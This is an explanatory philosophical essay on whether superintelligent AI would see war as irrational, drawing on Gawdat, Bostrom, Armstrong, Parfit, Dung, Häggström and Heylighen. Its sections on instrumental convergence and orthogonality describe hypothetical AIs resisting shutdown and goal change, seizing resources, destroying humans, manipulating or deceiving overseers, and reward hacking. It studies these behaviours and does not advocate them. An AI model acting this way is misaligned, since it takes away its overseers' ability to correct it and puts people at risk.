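# Would greater intelligence recognise war as irrational?

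## The claim and its parts

Many people expect that a sufficiently intelligent being would see war as a mistake and keep the peace. But intelligence, an understanding of right and wrong, and peaceful conduct need not go together. Philosophers have argued about how knowledge relates to good behaviour since Socrates, political scientists study why states fight wars that badly harm both sides, and psychologists compare the conduct of more and less intelligent people. The question now has practical importance because some people in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry expect machines to become more intelligent than any human.

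One of them is Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's division for ambitious experimental projects. In The Diary of CEO's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, he said that "when we fully hand over to AI, that's going to be our salvation". He thinks the danger is human stupidity. He expects 12 to 15 bad years first, with a clear downturn in 2027, because power-hungry leaders will command superintelligent machines. He thinks rivalry will then end human control, because if China hands its arsenal to AI, the United States will have to do the same or lose its advantage. Burleigh (2025), in *AI is gutting workforces*, a report for Fortune magazine, highlighted his remedy of replacing "evil" people at the top with AI. In June 2026 Gawdat returned to the programme in The Diary Of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower*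 (2026) and again said the danger lies in the people in charge of AI.

### Gawdat's argument from waste

Gawdat's optimism rests on both his low opinion of politicians and what he calls the minimum energy principle. He argues that the universe drifts from order towards disorder, which physicists describe as rising entropy. Intelligent beings restore order, and the more intelligent they are, the less they waste. For example, nobody who could build a business for $200,000 would choose to spend $1 million. War wastes "energy, explosives, money, power and people", so he concludes that a superintelligent AI would not wage it.

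In a second interview, Digital Disruption's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, Gawdat imagines a general who orders an AI army to kill a million people. The AI asks why the general is being so stupid, when it could talk to the enemy's AI in a microsecond and save everyone. Gawdat also answers the objection that clever people have started wars. He pictures a curve on which people do more good as they become more intelligent, until they are clever enough to become politicians or corporate leaders but not clever enough to talk to their enemies. At that point the effect turns harmful, and it becomes good again only at higher levels of intelligence. This lets him accept almost any record of clever warmongers, but it also makes his claim hard to test, because the part of the curve that matters is above the intelligence of any human.

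Bartlett asked Gawdat whether an AI built for efficiency would object to people's demands on health and social services, and Gawdat agreed that it would. Bartlett then suggested that such an AI would not want him to have children either. Gawdat replied that this follows only if one thinks of life as an inefficiency, whereas nature creates abundance through more life, as when more deer feed more tigers. Bartlett also asked what would happen if China and the United States each had an AI leader ordered to make its own country dominant. Gawdat conceded that this scenario will occur while humans still give the orders. He thinks that, later on, AIs will not see themselves as belonging to nations, and that an AI ordered to shrink humanity to a single person would eventually decide that this was "the wrong objective".

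Gawdat's defence of children and his trust that AIs will outgrow national orders both go beyond efficiency. Waste is spending more than a goal requires, so nobody can call an expense wasteful without knowing the goal. A conqueror who wants a province does not regard the shells that won it as wasted if he could not have won it with less. An agent must already value people's lives to count their deaths as a loss, and neither a preference for economy nor physics supplies that value. The thermodynamic principle of minimum energy describes the state a physical system settles into and implies nothing about a planner's aims.

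In the Digital Disruption interview, Gawdat calls intelligence a force without polarity, neither good nor bad in itself, and a few minutes later he calls superior intelligence altruistic by definition. He can hold both views only if "intelligence" changes its meaning, from skill at getting things done to skill at judging what is worth doing. He acknowledges that "inevitable" expresses his conviction and that nobody knows the future.

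### Four premises

Written out in full, the general claim has four steps:

1. A more intelligent agent judges more accurately.
2. An accurate judge sees that war is irrational or wrong.
3. An agent that sees this does not want war.
4. Agents that do not want war avoid it.

The conclusion follows only if all four steps are true. If each step independently has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent.

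*Intelligence* here means skill at reaching goals across many situations. A traveller shows it when she loses her phone and wallet in a strange city and still finds a bed, a doctor and a train home. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. If a man saves money to buy a piano because he loves to play, playing is his final goal, and the money and the piano are means to it.

*Moral understanding* is the ability to judge correctly what is right and wrong, and why. A shop assistant has it if she sees that keeping a confused customer's change would be wrong because it exploits his trust. *Moral motivation* is being moved to act on such a judgement. She has it if her judgement leads her to hand the money back, but she could also know that keeping the change is wrong and still keep it.

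The charges against war also differ, and proving one does not prove the others. An act is *irrational* if it serves the agent's own goals badly, like a lawsuit that costs £5,000 and recovers £200 for someone who only wanted money. It is *futile* if it cannot achieve its aim, like running after a train that has already left. It is *immoral* if it is wrong, like stealing an unlocked bicycle. The lawsuit is not futile, because it succeeds, and the theft may be neither futile nor irrational. A futile act can even be rational for someone with unusual goals. Soldiers in a doomed last stand, for example, may care more about staying with their comrades than about the outcome.

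### Prudence, morality and efficiency

People who make the claim usually mean one of three things: that whoever wages war loses more than they gain (the prudential version), that war is morally wrong (the moral version), or that war is wasteful (the efficiency version, which is Gawdat's). The premises mean something different in each version.

| Premise | Prudential | Moral | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
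| 1. More accurate judgement | Of costs, odds and alternatives | Of right and wrong | Of what each course uses up |
| 2. The verdict on war | Some available course serves the agent's goals better | All wars, or nearly all, are wrong | The agent could get the same result for less |
| 3. No wish for war | Follows from caring about one's own goals | Requires moral motivation | Requires a goal that makes the losses matter |
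| 4. War avoided | Requires an opponent who will settle and keep the settlement | The same, or a readiness to give way | The same as the prudential version |

The prudential version assumes the least about an agent's character. Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since an agent that misjudged losses and odds would be poor at reaching its goals, and premise 3 needs almost no defence. Premises 2 and 4 need more, because premise 2 may be true of some wars and false of others, and premise 4 depends on the other side.

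Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, asks why a superintelligence would exterminate humans even if its goals were incompatible with ours and it saw us as a threat. He argues that it could instead negotiate, deter us, manipulate us, isolate itself, or leave for the far greater resources of the solar system. This is a fair reply to the claim that extermination is the only logical outcome. It is weaker as an argument that the machine would keep the peace, because listing alternatives to violence does not show that the machine would prefer them. A machine that chose manipulation could also avoid war and still treat humans badly.

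In the moral version, the difficulty shifts to the earlier steps. If "judges more accurately" covers judgements of right and wrong, there must be facts about right and wrong for those judgements to match. Wars of self-defence, which many people think are right, are then a problem for Premise 2. Premise 3 holds only if the agent cares whether war is wrong.

Gawdat's version does not avoid these difficulties. It calls war wasteful without appealing to self-interest or conscience, but whether war is wasteful depends on whose losses count. If only the fighter's losses count, war is wasteful only when the fighter loses more than they gain, which is the argument from self-interest. An agent that counts everybody's losses already has moral concerns, so the argument then relies on conscience.

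### War as a means

Most people who start wars want something other than the war itself. Gawdat himself holds that war has two objectives, to make money for lenders and the arms industry and to deter enemies, and Bartlett suggested that leaders want status. On each of these accounts war is a means to an end, and people often choose means they dislike, as a patient may book an operation they dread.

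Suppose a ruler values holding a disputed province in peace at 100 and doing without it at 40. War offers a 60 per cent chance of winning the province and lowers the value of either outcome by 15. Its expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 − 15 = 61. The ruler can sincerely say that war is bad, since 61 is far below 100, and also that war is the best option, since 61 is better than 40. "Does not want war" in premise 3 is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that the agent does not want war for its own sake, which is true of nearly everyone, or that the agent will not choose war, which is the meaning required for the argument to work.

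Greater intelligence could move this ruler towards war or towards peace. With these values, war beats giving up the province whenever the chance of victory is above 25 per cent. Correcting an estimate of 60 per cent to a true figure of 20 would therefore lead the ruler to stay at peace, and the opposite correction would lead to war. Intelligence helps peace more reliably if it helps the ruler find another option, such as a division of the province that is worth more than 61 to the ruler and acceptable to the other side. Since both sides suffer losses in a war, such a division often ought to exist, so it is puzzling that rational opponents fight at all.

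### What people expect of intelligent machines

Gawdat's inference from intelligence to goodness is common. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett tested how readily people make it, using nine pre-registered studies with about 3,900 participants, mostly British. They contrasted the inference with philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.

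In one study, participants read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. They were told that experts had rated the agent's intelligence as either extremely high or very low. Participants thought the highly intelligent agent was more moral, whether it was human or machine. In a companion study, the agent started with low intelligence and then became much more intelligent, Tom by taking a pill and OmegaAI through a breakthrough in machine learning. Ratings of morality rose for both, but OmegaAI's rose 0.89 points more than Tom's on a seven-point scale.

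These results don't show what participants meant by "moral". They might have thought only that a clever machine would know the rules. Myers and Everett therefore ran further studies in which they told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has. They also separated moral competence from moral motivation. Competence, which is close to moral understanding, covered knowing moral norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes and explaining judgements. Motivation covered caring about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair.

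Participants expected more competence and more moral motivation from the more intelligent agent. Leaving aside the other factors in the design, the description of the agent's intelligence accounted for about 50 per cent of the variation in ratings of competence and 16 per cent for motivation. In the last study, the researchers asked participants directly how a leap in intelligence would change the agent. On average, they expected moral motivation to rise by 0.92 standard deviations for the AI and 0.89 for the human, and competence to rise by 1.25 for both.

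The same participants expected the agent to become more dangerous as well as more trustworthy. Greater intelligence made AI seem more dangerous in some of the nine studies, slightly less dangerous in others, and made no difference in the rest. So people do not simply conclude that an intelligent machine is safe, and they do not always link intelligence with goodness. Myers and Everett cite earlier work by Koverola and colleagues, who found that people associated superhuman ability with immorality when humans had acquired it through neurotechnology.

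All this is evidence about what people believe. The participants rated imaginary agents in short descriptions, and none of the questions concerned war. Their belief may look well founded at present, because more capable AI systems tend to match human moral intuitions better. Myers and Everett attribute that pattern largely to deliberate safety training, and warn that people who attribute it to intelligence may see less need for the training.

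### Evidence for each premise

Testing the belief means testing its premises separately. Researchers can partly check premise 1, on accuracy, by scoring forecasts of wars and crises against what happened. They can also test the moral reasoning of people and of language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and that answer and act by producing text. For the moral tests, they must first decide which answers are right.

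How to assess Premise 2 depends on which version is meant. The claim that every war is wrong belongs to moral philosophy. Assessing the claim that war is a bad bargain requires formal models of conflict, which specify when a settlement would leave both sides better off than fighting, and the history of what wars have brought the people who began them.

On premise 3, philosophers dispute whether a moral judgement can motivate anyone by itself. Psychologists can check whether people with higher cognitive ability cooperate more or support war less, although a pattern among humans, who share a long social evolution, may not hold for machines. Researchers can test whether more capable language models cooperate more as well as reason better.

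Premise 4 concerns relations between agents, so no study of a single mind can establish it. The relevant evidence comes from models of bargaining between rivals, from the historical record of states, and from simulated crises in which language models lead opposing countries.

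## Does understanding what is right bring the wish to do it?

The moral version of premise 3 is that an agent who sees that a war is wrong will not want to wage it. Philosophers disagree about whether moral understanding has this effect. Much of the dispute is about whether reasoning can settle which goals an agent ought to have, or only how to reach the goals the agent already has.

### Hume and Kant

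The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reasoning can show a traveller that the northern road is shorter, but this will not move her to take it unless she wants to arrive. For Hume, a desire is unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a false belief or when the person chooses means that will not work. He therefore accepted that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. That preference horrifies people because they have feelings such as sympathy, which argument cannot give to someone who lacks them.

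Immanuel Kant thought that reason binds the will directly. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that one basic law, the categorical imperative, requires every rational agent to act only on principles that they could also will everyone to follow. For example, a man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it breaks this law. If everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them, so he cannot will his principle as a universal law. His duty to be honest does not depend on what he wants, and Kant thought that respect for the law could move him to obey it.

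Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, read Kant as holding that more rational or intelligent beings have better moral insight and are better motivated to act on it. But near the start of the *Groundwork*, Kant lists understanding, wit and judgement among the gifts that can do great harm in a person without a good will, and he adds that a scoundrel's coolness makes him more dangerous. His account therefore supports the claim that intelligence produces peace only if an intelligent agent also has reason in Kant's fuller sense, which includes the capacity to judge goals and not just skill at reaching them.

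### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separated thinking from wanting, much as Hume did. His orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". An AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible. If the paperclip-maker became more intelligent, it would find better ways to make paperclips. It might take apart cities for their metal, and it would regard the inhabitants as an obstacle or as raw material.

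The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a system may need some intelligence before its goals can guide its decisions. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself would not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom's claim is also only about which agents are possible, so engineers might still find it hard to give a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, the particular goal they had in mind. He thinks a simple goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi, would probably be easier to build in than a concern for human welfare.

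Hume's theory would support the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate people by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if some moral facts move anyone who fully comprehends them, because full comprehension might require a faculty that an excellent planner could lack. Such a planner would challenge two steps of the argument for peace, because it would not fully understand that a wrongful war was wrong and would have no wish to avoid it.

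### Armstrong's narrower version

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of becoming much less efficient. Others are so complicated that the agent might need twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. He sets both kinds aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can have almost any of the remaining goals.

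Armstrong starts with ideal agents. A designer can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, a number that goes up when the agent does what the goal requires. AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reward-seeker, would pursue whichever signal the designer supplied. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines giving such an agent the job of designing a smaller one that could exist in our universe and would serve the same goal. Anyone who denies that this is possible must also accept, for example, that a rich society with a million years to work on the problem could never build an efficient agent with that goal, and that a determined society could not pursue the goal effectively itself. The second claim is very hard to believe if the goal is to conquer a neighbouring country. The thought experiment does not quite prove that the smaller agent is possible, since even a perfect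 designer would fail if no such design existed, but it makes the consequences of denying it look implausible.

Armstrong then argues that if engineers can build an AI of roughly human ability, they can presumably give it any motives that some human has had, from a saint's to a serial killer's. They could also give it goals outside this range. A man with a gun to his head will work carefully towards goals he does not share, and officials have organised the logistics of genocides for a salary. Armstrong suggests combining the one who threatens and the one who obeys in a single system, which would then serve whatever goal the threatening part measured.

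The last step is about AIs of superhuman ability. Armstrong argues that an opponent who expects all superintelligences built by humans to end up with one of a small set of goals, perhaps moral ones, has to say that designers who disliked this outcome would try to prevent it and always fail. He also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. A less intelligent AI with an ugly goal could ask the Oracle what each of its plans would lead to and carry out the best one. An opponent could answer that a wise Oracle would refuse to help plan a massacre. But every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of possible actions to plan its own, so the opponent has to believe that nobody could ever use this skill for anything else.

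Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for the AIs that people could build, not to have proved it. Some of his arguments fail if an AI is intelligent enough to deceive any group of human-level overseers. Even if every step is sound, his case shows that intelligent agents with terrible goals are possible but gives little evidence of how often they would arise.

### Conflict without hatred

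An agent can become dangerous without a cruel or warlike final goal. Bostrom argues that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, and he calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. An AI that wants to calculate pi can calculate more digits if it stays switched on, if nobody changes its goal, and if it has more computers and electricity. An AI that wants to count sand has the same reasons to protect itself and gather resources. The two AIs may therefore compete for the same power station, even though their final goals do not conflict.

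Even a modest goal can lead an AI to seek unlimited resources. Bostrom considers an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using resources to recheck the count. If nothing else matters to it and resources are easy to get, it has no reason to stop. Humans would be in its way if they could switch it off, and their bodies contain matter it could use. The AI could act against them without hating them or feeling anything like an urge to dominate. Bostrom compares instrumental goals to filing a tax return, which people do to avoid trouble, without any drive to file.

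The thesis gives a reason for conflict but does not show that conflict will occur. Bostrom's case for unlimited expansion applies to a superintelligence without serious rivals. When other agents have similar power, he says, strategic considerations complicate the argument in ways that nobody yet fully understands. Armstrong says that almost any agent would find the ability to cooperate useful, but that an AI would stop cooperating once cooperation no longer served its purpose. Two intelligent rivals might therefore share the power station as long as sharing served both their goals, and whether it would depends on how they bargain.

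### Are some goals irrational in themselves?

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that some goals are irrational in themselves. If he is right, Hume is wrong, and a fully rational agent would give up such goals. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasure and pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt just as much and that he will feel it himself. He has made no mistake about the facts, so Parfit concludes that the preference itself is irrational.

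The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) extends this reasoning in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, arguing that a vastly intelligent AI would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, just as it would see that the day of the week has no bearing on how bad a pain is. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that some moral claims are objectively true, and that an intellect able to work out the truths of mathematics and logic should work out the moral truths as well. He still gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50 per cent chance of being true. He also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who finds it strange that a paperclip-maker would master moral philosophy to deceive people but never use it to question its own goal. Aaronson accepts that this could happen but denies that it is obvious.

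Bostrom answers that Parfit may be right about the man, but that this would not affect the orthogonality thesis. The man could still be brilliant at prediction and planning, and he would use those skills to move all his suffering to Tuesdays. The philosopher Richard Chappell made a similar point in a comment on Bentham's Bulldog's post. He distinguished reasoning well, by weighing evidence and avoiding contradictions, from responding correctly to what matters. He compared the possible sets of beliefs to a huge spider's web with many centres, each a coherent position. Good reasoning leads a thinker from its starting point towards a nearby centre, but only one centre is the truth. Bentham's Bulldog replied that reasoning can also reveal deep truths that a thinker did not start with. He and Chappell both believe in objective moral truths, but they disagree about whether intelligence is enough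 to find them.

The American philosopher Sharon Street rejects Parfit's conclusion about the man himself. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Chappell discusses her suggestion that the example has more than one reading. On one reading, the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets the operation he arranged. His earlier and later selves are then effectively in conflict, which might explain much of what seems irrational about him. Chappell thinks the change of preferences complicates the case, and he favours a different reading.

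Street also defends the possibility of an "ideally coherent Caligula", an imaginary emperor who wants above all to torture people for fun. He has all the relevant facts, and his desires do not conflict with one another. Street holds that he has every reason to go on torturing. She adds that nobody else has a reason to share his aims, and that others may condemn him and stop him by force. If such a person is possible, more information and clearer thinking would not make him peaceful.

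*Practical Reason Not as Such* (Walden, 2018) contrasts Street's view with the opposing view of Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, who argues that anyone who reasons about what to do is already committed to the categorical imperative. Roughly, she argues that Caligula treats his own purposes as worth pursuing because they are the purposes of a rational being, so he must respect the purposes of other rational beings too. Street replies that merely being a reasoner commits a person to almost nothing. The difficulty for Korsgaard is the step from "my purposes matter to me" to "your purposes matter to me". Caligula can accept the first and deny the second without any obvious contradiction, and if there is one, he could notice it and not care.

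Walden thinks both philosophers overlook some sources of human action. People absorb shared patterns of thought from their society, much as they absorb its grammar, and cannot drop them at will. Someone who has learned to queue sees a line of people as something to wait in and never seriously considers walking past it. Walden argues that such patterns can help determine what reasons a person has. A real emperor who grew up among other people might therefore have reasons for mercy that do not appear in any list of his desires. But a machine or a person from another culture may not have absorbed the same patterns. Such patterns can also give people reasons for violence, as in Walden's example of a man whose code of honour leads him to answer an insult with a challenge to a duel.

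The coherent Caligula is strong evidence against the claim that intelligence necessarily leads to moral motivation. Philosophers who call him irrational usually mean that he fails to respond to reasons that he should, and a skilled planner could fail in that way. The example is much weaker evidence about what usually happens, because real people rarely have desires as orderly as his.

### Can an agent question its own goals?

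Müller and Cannon argue that people who fear superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. Their claim that a machine could escape human control assumes a general intelligence like ours, only greater. Their claim that it could have any goal assumes only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a fixed end. But humans can think about their goals and change them, including for moral reasons, so a being that exceeds us in nearly every kind of thinking should be able to do so too.

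Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, much improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. In the usual disaster stories, such a system could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why it could not also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no principled way to separate the thoughts it could have from those it could not.

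They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is. The general may realise that she should lose a battle to win the war. This example shows less than they need, because the general has changed only her means. She still aims to win the war and has not asked whether her side ought to be fighting it. Many able commanders have never raised that question in their work.

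Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could think about its goals, but doubts that it would often change them. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. While it deliberates, it can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would lead to, and by that standard keeping its present goal is nearly always better. Häggström grants that an outside threat could change the result. A more powerful AI might promise to build and maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the machine adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and to destroy every paperclip it found if the machine refused. The machine would agree because that would lead to more paperclips, without having learned anything about right and wrong.

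The philosopher Leonard Dung makes a related reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), pointing out that Bostrom's thesis is about final goals, not moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what people ought to do, and might write excellent papers on ethics, without caring about any of it. It could reconsider its goal but would have no motive to do so.

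This reply succeeds against the claim that the ability to question goals must lead to good ones. It works less well against the claim that it usually does, because humans do change their goals after thinking about them. Dung answers that people's truly final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they do not revise. This is doubtful, because hunger strikers let other aims override the drive to eat, and people come to care about strangers, causes and religions that no drive obviously requires. Dung also answers that training may fix an AI's goals separately from its intelligence, which could make machines different from us.

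Häggström also admits a weakness in his argument. He told a critic that a machine which gave up making paperclips for a worthier goal could never have had paperclips as its final goal. This reply assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is trying to defend. An agent with unsettled or conflicting goals, as most people have, might well be open to moral argument.

### When moral knowledge motivates

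Some philosophers accept *moral internalism*, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) examined moral realism as one of several possible objections to Bostrom's account, and judged these objections far from conclusive. In his later paper, he explained that the objection works only if there are moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act accordingly. If all three conditions held, every superintelligence would be moral. He calls the combination a "Tall Order" and doubts that it is true, but does not rule it out.

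Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which about 65 per cent of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45 per cent towards externalism, which denies that moral judgement necessarily motivates. If the answers to the two questions were independent, about 27 per cent would be both realists and internalists. The real share is probably smaller because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

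Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument needs. They think that a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can defeat it. A superintelligence might not be normal in the relevant way. Even if it were, other motives might outweigh its moral judgement. The ruler in the earlier example valued war at 61 and giving up the province at 40. If judging the war to be wrong lowered its value to him by 10, he would still prefer war, by 51 to 40. The judgement would have to lower it by more than 21 for him to prefer giving up the province.

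Dung then supposes, for the sake of argument, that the strong version of internalism is true. The usual counterexample is the *amoralist*, a person who knows all about morality and is not moved by it, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice about honesty and cheats whenever it suits her. Internalists accept that such a professor could exist, but they say she is not sincerely judging cheating to be wrong when she calls it wrong. Perhaps she only means that other people call it wrong, or she lacks a full grasp of the concept. In the same way, a superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. According to Dung, the internalist would conclude only that it had never made a genuine moral judgement.

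Dung's reply is effective because it shows that internalism moves the doubt from premise 3 to premise 2, that an accurate judge sees that war is wrong. If a moral judgement counts as sincere only when it motivates, premise 3 becomes true almost by definition, but we can no longer assume that a more intelligent agent will make sincere moral judgements. An agent could predict exactly which acts people will condemn, and explain why, without making such judgements. Häggström's conditions would still guarantee good conduct if all of them were true in the strong form he gives them. Dung shows that ordinary internalism does not establish them in that form, because it does not imply that intelligence is enough for genuine moral knowledge.

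### Learning values and facts together

Another argument links intelligence to goodness without claiming that the link is necessary. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) asks whether machines could come to reliably "detect and respond appropriately to" the ethically relevant features of situations. He suggests that this ability may share a root with the ability to respond to evidence. Part of the support is that psychopaths' indifference to others goes with certain cognitive deficits. If the two abilities develop together, engineers could not easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence.

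Dung replies to Railton, as he does to Müller and Cannon, that skill in moral reasoning does not determine what an agent wants. This shows that a superintelligence need not be moral, which Railton does not deny. But it does not fully answer him, because responding appropriately to someone's pain involves more than reasoning about it. If learning about the world tended to produce that kind of response, intelligent agents would usually have some moral motivation. Whether it does is a question about how minds develop, which definitions and thought experiments cannot answer.

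In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Heylighen makes the bolder claim that language models pick up human values together with human knowledge. Engineers first train these models to predict how human texts continue, and those texts are full of judgements about what is good, useful and decent. If a prompt begins "Killing innocent people is", a model is far more likely to continue with "wrong" than with "a type of motor sport". If someone asked for a plan to maximise paperclip production, a model would give advice about machinery and materials. Heylighen argues that it would not suggest using human flesh, because nothing in the training makes that a plausible next step.

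Heylighen also thinks that intelligence needs values to work. A chess game in which each of 60 turns offers about 30 moves could go in roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> ways, more than there are particles in the universe. No agent can examine every possible course of action, so it must notice what is relevant and ignore the rest. Philosophers and computer scientists call this difficulty the frame problem. In Heylighen's view, people solve it with the many overlapping values that evolution gave them, and language models solve it with the values they have learned from people. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have to check everything that might affect paperclips, such as termites or sunspots, and would never finish. He concludes that neither the orthogonality thesis nor instrumental convergence applies to language models.

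Heylighen is right that an intelligent agent needs some way to pick out what is relevant, but this does not mean it needs human ethics. Chess programs beat every human player while examining a tiny fraction of the possible games. They have learned which positions are promising, and this is not moral knowledge. Bostrom's argument also does not require a machine to remove every possible obstacle. An agent that cannot deal with termites, sunspots and everything else at once can still deal with the few obstacles that matter most, as generals do.

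Heylighen's point about language models is more persuasive, though it does not establish that they would be peaceful. People have written condemnations of murder, but also war propaganda, strategy manuals and serious defences of particular wars. A model that learned human values from these texts would also learn human disagreements about war. Heylighen describes the values in the texts as diverse and often inconsistent. He also argues that a language model has no goals beyond those its users give it. If so, it would have no wish of its own to conquer anyone, but it might still help a user who did. He accepts that developers must train models to refuse harmful requests, and that users sometimes get round these safeguards.

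Dung wrote two years before Heylighen, but one of his arguments counts against the idea that values and skills come together. In reinforcement learning, engineers reward a system for certain results, and the system learns to earn as much reward as it can. They can choose almost any reward, however silly, and still get a highly skilled system. Some systems trained on video games have learned to keep collecting points by moving in circles instead of playing the game. If the reward shapes the goal, as Dung thinks it does, a system can be very good at reaching a goal that nobody finds worthwhile.

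He acknowledges that nobody knows whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems from just any reward. If only some rewards produce such broad ability, they may also limit the goals that a very intelligent system could have. The argument may not apply to systems trained only to predict text, since some philosophers deny that these have goals. Commercial language models fall in between, because developers first train them on text and then use reinforcement learning to change how they behave. The first stage may give a model largely decent habits, as Heylighen expects. But the second stage can strengthen or weaken those habits, and a developer who wanted a ruthless military planner would choose rewards that weaken them.

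The evidence about training therefore doesn't rule out that highly intelligent systems will usually have decent values. If they do, it may be because people chose the texts and rewards carefully, much as Myers and Everett argued about today's systems, and an army or a dictator could choose differently.

### How far goals might converge

Häggström credits Armstrong with a middle position between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. An AI's final goal may change as the AI reflects and learns. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the AI could settle on almost any goal, whereas if the Tall Order is true, it always settles on the goal that correct morality prescribes. In the middle position, there are a moderate number of goals it could settle on, and an AI that starts near one of them moves towards it. Designers could not then give an AI any lasting goal they liked, but they could try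 to start it near a good one.

This is a reasonable way to think about the claim that intelligent agents are usually moral. It fits what Railton and Heylighen say about learning, and it leaves room for the coherent Caligula, who has settled on terrible values. But it makes the starting point very important. An AI that began with a broad mixture of human concerns might become kinder as it reflected, while one that began with the single aim of making its country dominant might only become more consistent. Häggström suggests that the main task would then be to find out which end points are good and which starting points lead to them. So far nobody has done this for any artificial mind.

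Even an agent that always did what morality required might not keep the peace. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the correct morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. A perfectly moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are not very efficient at this, so it would destroy them. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would go to pleasure. Without such a compromise, people would have to fight a machine with entirely moral motives or die.

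## Would a perfect moral reasoner reject every war?

An agent that understood right and wrong perfectly and always acted on that understanding would keep out of every war only if every war is wrong. Absolute pacifists believe that every war is wrong. Contingent pacifists believe that a war could be right in principle but that real wars almost never are. Just war theorists believe that some real wars are right, and that people may even have a duty to fight them.

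The word "war" can mislead because it can mean either a whole conflict or one side's part in it, as the American philosopher Jeff McMahan points out in *The Prevention of Unjust Wars*. The Second World War as a whole was a great evil, but it was neither just nor unjust, because it included both Britain's just war against Germany and Germany's unjust wars against its neighbours. Nearly everyone agrees that wars in the first sense are terrible, and Gawdat's complaint about wasted lives and money concerns war in this sense. But an agent deciding whether to fight has to judge its own side's war, and it cannot do that just by observing that the whole conflict is a disaster.

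### Holmes and the killing of innocent people

Some defenders of absolute pacifism admit that it has troubling consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism* cites Michael Allen Fox, who concludes that even military action to protect people from severe human rights abuses is wrong.

McMahan (2010), in *Pacifism and Moral Theory*, raises a problem for pacifists who forbid all war but allow individual self-defence. If ten thousand citizens each shoot an attacker to save their own lives, their acts of self-defence may together amount to a war. To rule that war out, the pacifist seems to need an absolute ban on something like intentional killing, which would also rule out self-defence. Some pacifists answer that war is a different kind of violence. Someone who shoots a man coming at her with a knife can cite his attack as her reason, whereas a gunner shelling a barracks knows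 nothing about the people inside. That describes most wars well, but not the war fought by the ten thousand citizens, who each shoot their own attacker.

The American philosopher Robert Holmes avoids this difficulty in *On War and Morality* (1989) by objecting to the killing of people who threaten nobody. He argues that modern armies cannot fight without killing some of these innocent people, such as children who live beside a railway that bombers attack, and that good results do not justify killing them. He also holds that a war is unjustified if the acts needed to wage it are unjustified. He concludes that no modern war is justified, whatever its cause.

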